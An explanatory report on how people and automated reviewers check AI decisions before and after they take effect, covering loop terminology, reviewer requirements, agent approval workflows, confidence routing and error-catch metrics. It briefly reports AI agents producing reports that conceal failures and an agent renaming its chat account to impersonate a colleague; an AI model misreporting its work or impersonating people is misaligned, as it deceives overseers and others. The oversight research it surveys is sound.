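# Human review of AI decisions before they take effect, and the shift to automated auditing afterwards

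## What it means to review an AI decision before it takes effect

Many organisations let an AI system propose a decision but require a person to approve it before it takes effect. Hospitals, welfare offices, insurers, armed forces and software companies all use some form of this arrangement. For example, a customer writes to her bank to say that a shop has charged her twice. An AI system reads the message, checks the account and proposes a refund of £60. The proposal appears on a clerk's screen with buttons to approve or refuse it, and the bank pays nothing until the clerk approves.

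The commit point is the moment a proposed decision or action takes effect in the world, such as when the money leaves the bank, a file is deleted, or a letter that stops someone's pension is posted. The clerk is doing prior review, which is a check before the commit point that can stop or change the action. A clerk who could read the proposal but not refuse it would not be doing prior review.

The bank could instead give the clerk's job to a second AI model, called an automated reviewer, that approves or blocks each refund. Or it could pay every refund immediately and have someone go through the records a week later. This later check is an asynchronous audit, which examines recorded actions after the commit point without making the system wait.

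### Who reviews, and when

Phrases such as "human oversight" tend to blur two separate questions: who reviews the decision, and whether the review comes before or after the commit point. Either a person or a machine can review at either time, which gives four combinations.

| | Before the commit point | After the commit point |
|---|---|---|
| **A person reviews** | A clerk approves each refund before the bank pays it | A supervisor reads a sample of last week's refunds |
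| **A machine reviews** | A second AI model blocks a refund that does not match the account history | An AI model searches the month's payment records for suspicious patterns |

A bank could use all four at once, but they serve different purposes. A good reviewer prevents the harm before the commit point, while an auditor can only limit it, repair it where possible, and change how the system handles later cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, puts most weight on prevention. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the period before an output takes effect as the "critical window" for human intervention.

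Auditors have the advantage of seeing many cases together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer following a system's behaviour over many cases and eventually retraining it. A system may treat one group of customers worse than another without any single refusal looking wrong, so the pattern shows only across many cases. Auditors also need to look at the right cases. A bank that audited only the refunds it had paid would never find the customers it had wrongly turned away. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists sampling at a defined rate, such as a tenth of all decision logs, with different types of outcome in the sample.

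A check is prior review if it happens before the decision takes effect, however long after the system made the decision. Suppose the bank collects proposed refunds all day and releases them in the evening, after a clerk has read the whole batch. The clerk reads some of them eight hours after the system produced them, but this is still prior review because no customer has received anything. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, Baum and Laux (2026) also draw the line at whether someone can intervene before the particular output becomes effective.

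People can also exert control by setting limits in advance, which Baum and Laux call the anticipatory mode. The bank might let the system pay refunds under £20 on its own and hold the rest for a clerk to review. Setting the £20 limit fits neither column of the table because it doesn't involve reviewing any refunds, but it determines which refunds a reviewer sees.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions of human review describe the person as in, on or out of the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines these terms for weapons. A human is in the loop if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human is on the loop if the weapon can do both by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it. The human is out of the loop if the weapon needs no human input or interaction.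 In the bank example, the clerk is in the loop when the system cannot pay without her approval, on the loop when it pays after an hour unless she stops it, and out of the loop when it pays without involving her.

Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. An older, influential scale of automation places the two arrangements next to each other, at levels 5 and 6, as if the second only gave the machine a little more authority. Baum and Laux rightly object that the person's causal role is different in kind. If the bank clerk who reviews refunds is away, the customer has to wait for her money with a gate, but with a switch the bank pays whether or not the refund is right, so the clerk's absence has the same effect as her approval. Both arrangements still count as prior review, because the clerk can stop the payment before it leaves.

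Few writers keep to a strict definition of "human in the loop". Baum and Laux call the vocabulary "vexingly ambiguous" and note that computer scientists use the phrase both for someone who labels training data and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, an editorial on automated decision-making, apply it to any process or design with human oversight, intervention and collaboration built in. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to requirements, design, development, deployment, use, operations and governance, which includes almost everyone who works on or uses a system.

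Military terms are also ambiguous about human involvement. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, compares its own terms with those of a US directive. The directive's term "autonomous weapon system" covers both weapons with no human involvement and weapons under human supervision.

"On the loop" is the most ambiguous of the three phrases because it can describe oversight either before or after a decision takes effect. Human Rights Watch uses it for an operator who can break off an attack. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), following Baum and Laux, also uses it for people who review a system periodically and make corrections later. A customer or regulator who is told that a system "has a human in the loop" therefore learns very little without also knowing who can stop what, when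 they can do so, and what happens if they do nothing.

### Three origins of the phrase

Some of this confusion comes from the phrase's history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

In engineering, a control loop is a cycle of measuring, acting and measuring again. A pilot who holds altitude by hand is part of the loop, because she reads the altimeter, moves the controls and reads the altimeter again. An autopilot runs the loop without her, and she supervises it. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined this relationship in remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine experts, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) defined supervisory control as starting, monitoring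 and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Their examples included nuclear power plants and modern aircraft. They also complained that government and industry were adopting the new computer systems whether or not anyone knew how to design them for human supervisors. In this tradition, the supervisor's job is to notice problems and correct them.

For military planners, the loop was the "OODA loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting in combat. The person in this loop authorises actions and is responsible for their consequences. In its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, the US Air Force expected technology to shrink the cycle to micro- or nanoseconds by 2047. People would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The Air Force added that political and military leaders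 would first have to resolve legal and ethical questions, including who is responsible for a machine's mistakes.

In machine learning, the person in the loop often labels data. In active learning, for example, the system repeatedly selects the examples it is most uncertain about, and a human annotator labels them to improve the model. Such a loop may have no commit point, because the label doesn't trigger an action such as a payment or a missile launch. The annotator improves future outputs but doesn't stop any current one.

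Mitchell and colleagues argue that the three lineages have converged. The user of a current AI system must prevent unintended harm and authorise consequential actions, and developers can train later models on the same interactions. A careless approval can therefore cause harm both by letting a bad action through and by teaching a later model from it.

### What a reviewer needs

For a review to count, the reviewer must see the decision before it takes effect and have information, time, competence, authority and a reason to use them. Researchers and regulators group these requirements differently. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most precise account, in which a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over her own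 actions, and intentions that fit the role. The paper treats effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much of each condition is enough depends on the setting.

The reviewer needs information about the facts of the case, not only the system's conclusion. Gaube and colleagues break this requirement into steps: the relevant cues must be available, and the reviewer must notice them and interpret them correctly. A clerk who sees only "duplicate charge, refund £60" cannot form her own view unless she can open the account and look for the two charges. Baum and Laux similarly propose testing whether the reviewer could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means. If she could not, her value as an independent check is in doubt, however conscientious she is.

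Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer with only seconds to respond may never learn what is wrong, and that if the option to override lasts only a split second, she also has no power to intervene. During long stretches of uneventful watching, a normal person's mind wanders, so the EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their formal definition because, they argue, it works through the other conditions, since a competent person is more likely to know what is happening and to use their powers well. The EDPS cites an example of missing competence from the Basque Country, where judges and police officers reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe violence between partners, and were unsure how much weight to give the scores.

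Authority is the power to block a decision. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, expects a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The power a reviewer needs depends on the system. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a factory robot might need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and report problems to the provider. Formal authority can also be difficult to use in practice. Poland's public employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the right to override it. But according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited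 overrides.

A reviewer who is able to override a system may still have no reason to do so. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments. The EDPS finds that its staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system but worked to targets that rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may let an output stand if they must file a report whenever they override the system and fear they could not justify their decision. They also warn against giving one person conflicting jobs, such as asking a hiring manager both to pick the strongest candidates and to correct the system's unfairness.

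Review is nominal when the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. This matters legally because European rules on automated decisions and high-risk AI depend partly on whether human involvement is real.

### From one decision to hundreds

The refund clerk reviews one proposal at a time, which is harder to do with an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Suppose the bank tells an agent to clear a backlog of fifty complaints. For each one, the agent might open the account, search the payment records, read the refund policy, write to the shop, issue the refund, update the customer's file, send the customer a reply and close the case. That is eight actions per complaint and 400 in all, and several of the eight have their own commit point. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents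 generate such intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. Reading only the final result is inadequate because the payments have already gone out, and agents sometimes produce reports that conceal failures. If the bank instead asks the clerk to approve every step, she may stop paying attention to what she approves, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Agents also make it harder to say what "the decision" is. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car in which one person is in the loop for lane changes, which she must confirm, and on the loop for the route, which she can override. Similarly, a clerk who approves the agent's plan and then goes home is in the loop for the plan and out of the loop for all fifty refunds, though the bank could truthfully describe the arrangement as human approval.

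We need evidence to know how much protection these checks give. How do experts check a model's output, and how often do doctors, teachers and programmers stop one that is wrong? How can an organisation measure this before a serious error occurs? Why do capable people let mistakes through, and what helps them avoid it? When does a legal duty of human involvement lead to more than a formal sign-off? Which actions should wait for a person, and which can an automated reviewer clear? How many of the errors that get past these reviewers do audits find, and how soon?

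## How experts check a model's output before it is used

Some organisations ask experts to form a view before seeing the model's answer, while others show them the answer first. One approval may cover a single action or a whole plan, and many organisations send only some cases to reviewers. These choices determine what reviewers can compare the output with, and therefore which errors they can find.

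### Judging before or after seeing the model's answer

Hospitals have added AI to breast cancer screening in different ways, so these approaches can be compared. In screening, a radiologist looks at X-ray images of a woman's breasts and decides whether she may need further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where radiologists chose for each examination whether to use an AI system.

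With the system's "safety net" feature, the radiologist first reads the images unaided. If she finds nothing suspicious in images that the software rates as highly suspicious, an alert marks the region, and she has to look again and accept or reject the suggestion. She can compare the software's answer with the images and her own first reading. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw alerts for 2,233 and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Examinations in the safety net took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for those the software left unclassified, although suspicious images probably take longer anyway. No alert appears for a cancer that both the radiologist and the software miss.

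The same product can also show its answer before the radiologist opens the images, by tagging the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist. Radiologists read these in a median of 16 seconds, though the tag may explain only part of the speed, since clear images are quick to read. *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a reader study in which radiologists took about as long with the software's findings (149 seconds) as without them (146 seconds).

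A radiologist who sees the model's tag before reading the images can still check it against them, but she has no independent reading to compare it with. If she agrees with the tag, nobody can tell whether she would have reached the same view alone. She may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. The later section on why reviewers miss errors discusses whether reading the images first reduces this bias.

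### When two people must agree

In the German screening programme, two radiologists read each examination independently, and the programme clears a woman only if both find nothing suspicious. Otherwise, they discuss the images with a head radiologist in a consensus conference and decide whether to call her back. In the AI group that Eisemann and colleagues followed, this process found cancer in 20 women whose images the software had tagged as normal. For more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists was using the AI system, so the other radiologist's reading was often independent of the software too.

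In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) kept both radiologists blind to the software and gave it a separate vote. Any of the three could send a case to the conference, where the radiologists could see the software's findings. Among 15,356 women, the three readers together found 115 cancers. Ten of these were found only by the software, which missed 13 that the radiologists had caught, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. Second opinions are most useful when the readers make different mistakes, as they did here.

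The extra vote also added work. The number of cases discussed in conference rose from 1,403 to 2,264, about 86 more for each extra cancer found, and the programme called back 149 more women. All three readers can still agree and miss a cancer. Lehnen and colleagues counted only cancers that at least one of the three had found, so the sensitivity they report for the three together is 100% by definition.

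### Approving an agent's plan or its actions

An organisation that uses an agent also has to decide how much work one approval covers. Software teams often approve a whole set of changes together. Microsoft's *Design human-in-the-loop workflows* teaches developers a procedure in which a coding agent opens a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) and includes its plan and the level of risk. Automated tests and scans check the changes, and then the people responsible for that part of the program approve or refuse them. Putting the new version into live use requires a further approval. Microsoft sets no time for the review but advises teams to keep pull requests small and supply test results to speed it up.

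The reviewer can compare the changes with the plan, the test results and her knowledge of the program. Tests cannot reveal faults they do not cover, and a sensible plan can go wrong in execution. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors to their origins in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents working on a shared task. The median error began 18% of the way through the run. In 44 runs, the error began while an agent was carrying out an operation or interpreting a result, so someone who had approved only an opening plan would not have seen it. An AI model did the tracing. The sample contains only failures, so these figures do not measure how often agents fail.

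Approving each action brings the reviewer closer to the commit point. At one organisation that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed, an agent recommends operations on the company's computer systems and engineers decide whether to carry them out. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, explains how to build such a check:

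1. The agent pauses before a risky operation.
2. The system saves the proposed action with the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences.
3. One or more reviewers read this record and approve or refuse the action.
4. If nobody answers within a time limit set by the organisation, the system passes the request to someone else or falls back to a safe default, usually blocking the action.

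AWS also describes standing permissions, in which a reviewer approves a narrow pattern of action once and later actions that match it go ahead without her. This saves time, but she has to decide before she knows the particular cases.

Even a careful reviewer can miss an error that involves several actions if she checks them one at a time. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some files. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. A reviewer might have refused the renaming, but the message could have looked harmless on its own, and she would have had nothing to refuse while the agent waited. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. A reviewer who sees only the next proposed action would not have that evidence.

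People have intervened fairly often in the work of most agents in use. Pan and colleagues surveyed the developers of 86 systems in production or pilot use. Among the 60 systems whose developers reported how many steps the agent runs before a person intervenes, 68% ran at most ten and 47% ran fewer than five. Developers said in interviews that they limited the steps deliberately, partly because agents plan unpredictably. The survey ran from July to October 2025 and probably over-represents the researchers' professional networks, so it is a poor guide to how long agents run today.

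### Sending only some cases to people

Reviewing every case is often too expensive, so many organisations let a rule or the model itself choose which cases a person sees. Texas does this with written answers in its school exams. Developers built a scoring engine from 3,000 answers that people had already scored, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. The engine scores every answer, and at least a quarter then go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide for Texas schools, explains that these include answers on which the engine has low confidence and those that a rule picks out, such as very short answers or answers in another language. The state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000 the year before.

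A model's confidence score should be higher when its output is more likely to be right. The organisation chooses a threshold, accepts outputs that score at or above it, and sends the rest to people. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method to classify reports of workplace injuries, and by the 2019 survey its model assigned about 85% of the codes. To choose the threshold, the Bureau tries several values on cases whose correct codes it knows. For each value, it uses the model's code for cases that score at or above the threshold and the human code for the rest. It then keeps the value that gives the best overall quality, counting both human and model mistakes.

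Suppose the bank from the previous section receives 1,000 refund proposals, 800 right and 200 wrong. It sends the 300 with the lowest confidence scores to a clerk, who decides 90% of them correctly. The table compares a useful confidence score with an uninformative one, which in effect sends the clerk a random 300.

| | Useful score | Uninformative score |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals the clerk sees | 300 | 300 |
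| Wrong proposals among them | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong proposals that nobody sees | 80 | 140 |
| Right decisions by the clerk | 270 | 270 |
| Right decisions without review | 620 | 560 |
| Right decisions in total | 890 | 830 |

Overall reliability is R = c × a + (1 − c) × h, where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the accuracy within that share, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right. With the useful score, R is 0.7 × 0.886 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.89. The bank would have to send the clerk 900 proposals instead of 300 to reach the same 89% with the uninformative score.

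The model is confident in the 80 wrong proposals in the first column, so they never reach the clerk and she cannot catch them. Even if she made no mistakes, the total would rise only to 920. To find out how common such errors are, an organisation has to check some of the confident outputs too. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed send experts a random sample of confident outputs along with the low-confidence cases, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics also holds back a sample for continual checking.

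### Why equal accuracy can require unequal review

Two models with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review if one model's confidence scores are better at identifying its mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had been injured after a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence score. The researchers used half the cases to choose each system's confidence threshold for accepting answers without review, then tested the threshold on the other half. A system passed if the evidence supported a reliability of at least 76%, counting both the answers accepted automatically and those sent to people.

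GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first half and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, a difference of one case in 375. But to reach the target, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were right. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet 5 had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for a score unrelated to correctness.

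The researchers picked this pair to illustrate the effect, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy and the quality of the confidence score across all 16 systems. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because many systems state only a few distinct confidence values, which limits where the threshold can be set. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed human review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax-M3 for only 33.9%, though the two were equally accurate and Qwen had the better confidence score. Qwen's closest available threshold sent people far more cases than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used just five values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

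No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would correctly settle 90% of the cases they received. Sonnet 5 would still have passed if that figure were 68%, but GPT-5.4 needed at least 81%. A model that is worse at flagging its own errors therefore needs more reviews and better reviewers.

When an AI tool doesn't state its confidence, reviewers have no basis for skipping any of its output. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran AI tools on six kinds of financial document work and calculated how much a person would have to check to keep remaining errors within 1%. Reviewers would have to check 100% of the output from tools that stated no confidence, and 49% from tools that cited their sources and stated a confidence. But the tools that did both stayed within the error limit on new cases in only 17 of 20 set-ups, and on summaries of real financial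 filings, stated confidence was almost useless for telling right from wrong. Choosing the confidence threshold with hindsight would have lowered the 49% to 40%, so an organisation that tests a threshold on the same cases it used to choose it will underestimate the work.

### How routing choices change what reviewers see

Small technical choices can change the number of cases that reach reviewers. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used eight set-ups of GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. The set-ups differed in details such as the instructions and whether the model wrote out its reasoning. They were almost equally accurate, agreeing with human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of questions. But when Yorke flagged every output with a score below 0.99 for human review, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the set-ups.

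With the standard set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs, and accuracy among the rest rose from 69.6% to 83.6%. When the model was set up to reason step by step, the rule flagged 0.9%, and accuracy among the rest hardly changed. A reviewer would have seen about 11 of the 1,200 questions, although nearly a third of the labels disagreed with the human coding. The cause may be how Yorke extracted the score, which was the model's highest probability for any topic at one point in its output. When the model reasoned first, that point could come before its final answer. An organisation could make the same mistake without noticing, because the wording of a rule that sends uncertain cases to people doesn't show how many cases it will flag.

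Sending people only the questions on which set-ups disagree can miss errors. In Yorke's data, this rule would have sent people 291 questions, but it would have left out another 191 for which all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human label was different. Some of those may be mistakes by the human coders. The routing was hypothetical and no reviewers took part, so the study shows which outputs would reach people but not what people would do with them.

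In the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored breast images from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the others. This cut reading work by 44.2%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past examinations. The older version gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. But both gave a 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, so under the MASAI rule only one radiologist would have read the rest.

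A threshold can also stop working when an organisation moves the model to a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers ran Google's breast screening software at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, without letting it affect patients' care, and had to reset the threshold because the data had shifted.

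### When the model points to the error

Reviewers can also use a model to decide which parts of a case to check. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Caseworkers calculate each household's benefit, and some states have an experienced colleague check selected cases before paying. In one state, checking only income took under 5 minutes per case, while a broader check took about 7.5 minutes in timing exercises. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to fund part of the benefits themselves.

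The simulation used real records of past errors but simulated the AI flags and the reviewers. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a model would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file, and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors it flagged. Of 1,000 visible errors, the model would therefore flag 800 and the reviewers would correct 640. If reviewers corrected only half of the flagged errors, they would correct 400, even with the same model.

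The simulation covered the 27 states and districts that started at or above the 6% limit. Checking only the AI flags brought 19 of them below it. Checking the cases that a statistical model ranked most likely to contain an error, without AI flags, brought 25 below the limit, and combining the two methods brought 26 below. Where both succeeded, checking by risk alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. Part of that advantage comes from Chohlas-Wood's assumptions that reviewers spend 5 minutes on a flag and succeed 80% of the time, but spend 10 minutes on each part of a case they search unaided and succeed 50% of the time. The combination remained cheaper in most places when he varied these figures, but nobody has shown that a model can find SNAP errors this reliably.

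Some errors leave no trace in the file. If an applicant never mentions a second job, the model has no document to compare with her stated income. When Chohlas-Wood changed which kinds of error the model could detect, the number of places that succeeded with flags alone ranged from 14 to all 27. Flags can also draw attention away from other errors. In the combined approach, reviewers checked only the flagged problem in a flagged case, so they could miss a mistake in a household's income if the model had flagged only its rent. This was one reason Washington, D.C., stayed above the limit.

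## How to measure whether a reviewer catches errors

Suppose the bank's AI system proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A clerk reviews them all before the bank pays.

| | Wrong proposals | Right proposals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk refuses | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Clerk approves | 50 | 855 | 905 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Three rates describe her work:

- The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful outputs that a reviewer stops or corrects. Hers is 50 out of 100, or 50%.
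- The false alarm rate is the share of correct or harmless outputs that a reviewer wrongly stops or changes. Hers is 45 out of 900, or 5%.
- The override rate is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that a reviewer rejects or changes. Hers is 95 out of 1,000, or 9.5%.

The bank can read the override rate from its own records. To calculate the other two, someone has to find out which proposals were right, and that is the hard part of measuring a reviewer.

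Stopping an error is also different from correcting it. If a customer is owed £50 and the clerk changes a proposed refund of £60 to £40, she has noticed a problem but the customer still gets the wrong amount. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested AI reviewers on financial briefs and counted an error as caught only if the reviewer replaced it with the true figure.

### Why an approval rate proves little

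Imagine two clerks who each approve 990 of 1,000 refunds. The first works with a system that made ten mistakes, and she refuses exactly those ten. The second refuses ten at random. Both have an approval rate of 99%, but her catch rate is 100% and his expected catch rate is 1%. A clerk who approved everything would catch no mistakes, yet have an approval rate only one point higher.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so careful users might approve nearly as many as careless ones. The approval rate is therefore less informative than an experiment in which 1,053 testers each saw one planted dangerous command and 13.6% of them stopped it.

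A high override rate does not prove that review is good either, according to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026). Nearly half of the clerk's 95 refusals were mistakes.

A high catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 AI models 114 pairs of chip designs written as code. Each pair had one correct design and one with a bug, and the models judged each design separately. GPT-4.1 caught 98.2% of the bugs and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 96.5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, while Haiku rejected 1.8%.

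*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) separates a reviewer's skill from her readiness to object, using signal detection theory. If H is the catch rate and F the false alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first number, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, and it is 0 for someone who is guessing. The second, c, is her threshold, and it falls below 0 if she objects readily. On Mahmud's figures, Haiku has a d′ of 3.9 and a c of 0.1, while GPT-4.1 has a d′ of 1.9 and a c of −1.2. GPT-4.1 caught slightly more bugs only because it objected to most of what it saw.

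### When review improves on the model alone

Let a be the probability that the model is right, h the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that she spoils. She leaves a(1 − f) of the answers correct and turns another (1 − a)h from wrong to right, so

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

Suppose an AI makes the correct decision in a fraction a of cases, and a reviewer corrects a fraction h of its wrong decisions but wrongly overturns a fraction f of its correct ones. Review changes accuracy by (1 − a)h − af, so it raises accuracy only if (1 − a)h is greater than af.

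For the clerk, a is 0.9, h is 0.5 and f is 0.05. Final accuracy is 0.855 + 0.05, or 90.5%, half a percentage point better than the model alone. Her review would stop improving accuracy if she spoiled about 5.6% of the right proposals. At 6%, accuracy would be 89.6%, and the bank would make fewer mistakes without her.

The condition is equivalent to h/f > a/(1 − a), where a/(1 − a) is the model's odds of being right. These odds rise as the model improves, so the condition gets harder to meet. If the model is right nine times for each time it is wrong, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

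| Model accuracy | Required ratio of h to f | Break-even f if she corrects half the errors | Break-even f if she corrects every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

A reviewer can therefore go from helpful to harmful without changing how she works. If the bank upgrades to a model that is right 95% of the time, and the clerk still corrects half the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the right answers, accuracy falls to 92.75%. The real result could be worse, since a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

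In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital where an AI tool diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and the doctors who check it would get 80% right on their own. If the doctors replaced every diagnosis with their own, accuracy would fall to 80%. They can improve on the tool only if they know which of its diagnoses to keep. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as reducing the risks from both the AI and human intervention.

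### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, but a bank may lose more by paying a wrong refund than by refusing a right one. Let M be the cost of a wrong output that takes effect, S the cost of spoiling a right one, and k the cost of reviewing one case. Review is then worth having if

(1 − a)hM > afS + k

The clerk who wrongly refuses 6% of good refunds lowers accuracy to 89.6%, but she can still save the bank money. Suppose each wrong refund costs the bank £60, each good refund she refuses takes £15 of staff time to put right, and each review costs £1. Over 1,000 proposals, she saves £3,000 by stopping 50 wrong refunds, while refusing 54 good ones costs £810 and her reviews cost £1,000. The bank is £1,190 better off.

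Costs also affect how suspicious a reviewer should be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a rule for this. In the simplest case, she should change an output only if her evidence is at least (a/(1 − a)) × (S/M) times as likely for a wrong output as for a right one. If the model is 90% accurate and errors have equal cost, this threshold is 9. With the bank's costs it is 2.25, so the clerk should refuse some refunds that she thinks are probably fine.

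The same reasoning applies to the decision to use AI at all. Lijo divides the minutes a tool saves per task by the extra errors per task that get past the person checking it. The result is how long each error can take to fix before the tool stops being worthwhile. In one experiment, management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but only 60.0% reached the right answer, compared with 84.5%. By Lijo's calculation, GPT-4 was worth using on this problem only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

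### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

The most direct way to estimate a reviewer's catch rate is to place known errors among real cases and count how many of the errors she stops. The organisation also has to make sure that any planted error she approves never takes effect.

Airports have tested screeners for years by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot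 the fakes will score better without getting better at finding real weapons.

Seeded errors can also be easier to catch than real ones for other reasons. On the 42 chip designs where Mahmud had both kinds of bug, the AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 seeded ones. The seeded bugs typically changed a single symbol, while the real ones came from AI-written code that looked right as a whole. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger gap in a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it scores as doubtful. For the kinds of seeded error that relied on an AI judge, the system withheld 70% to 90%, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced by itself. It also withheld at least a third of the answers that researchers had left unchanged, so it would have withheld some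 of the altered answers even without the seeded errors.

People also respond differently to inserted and naturally occurring errors. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 programming students who received faulty AI-written code. Students were more likely to fix the code on their next attempt if the researchers had inserted the bug than if it had arisen naturally. They already knew from failed tests that something was wrong, so this is evidence more about repairing errors than about noticing them.

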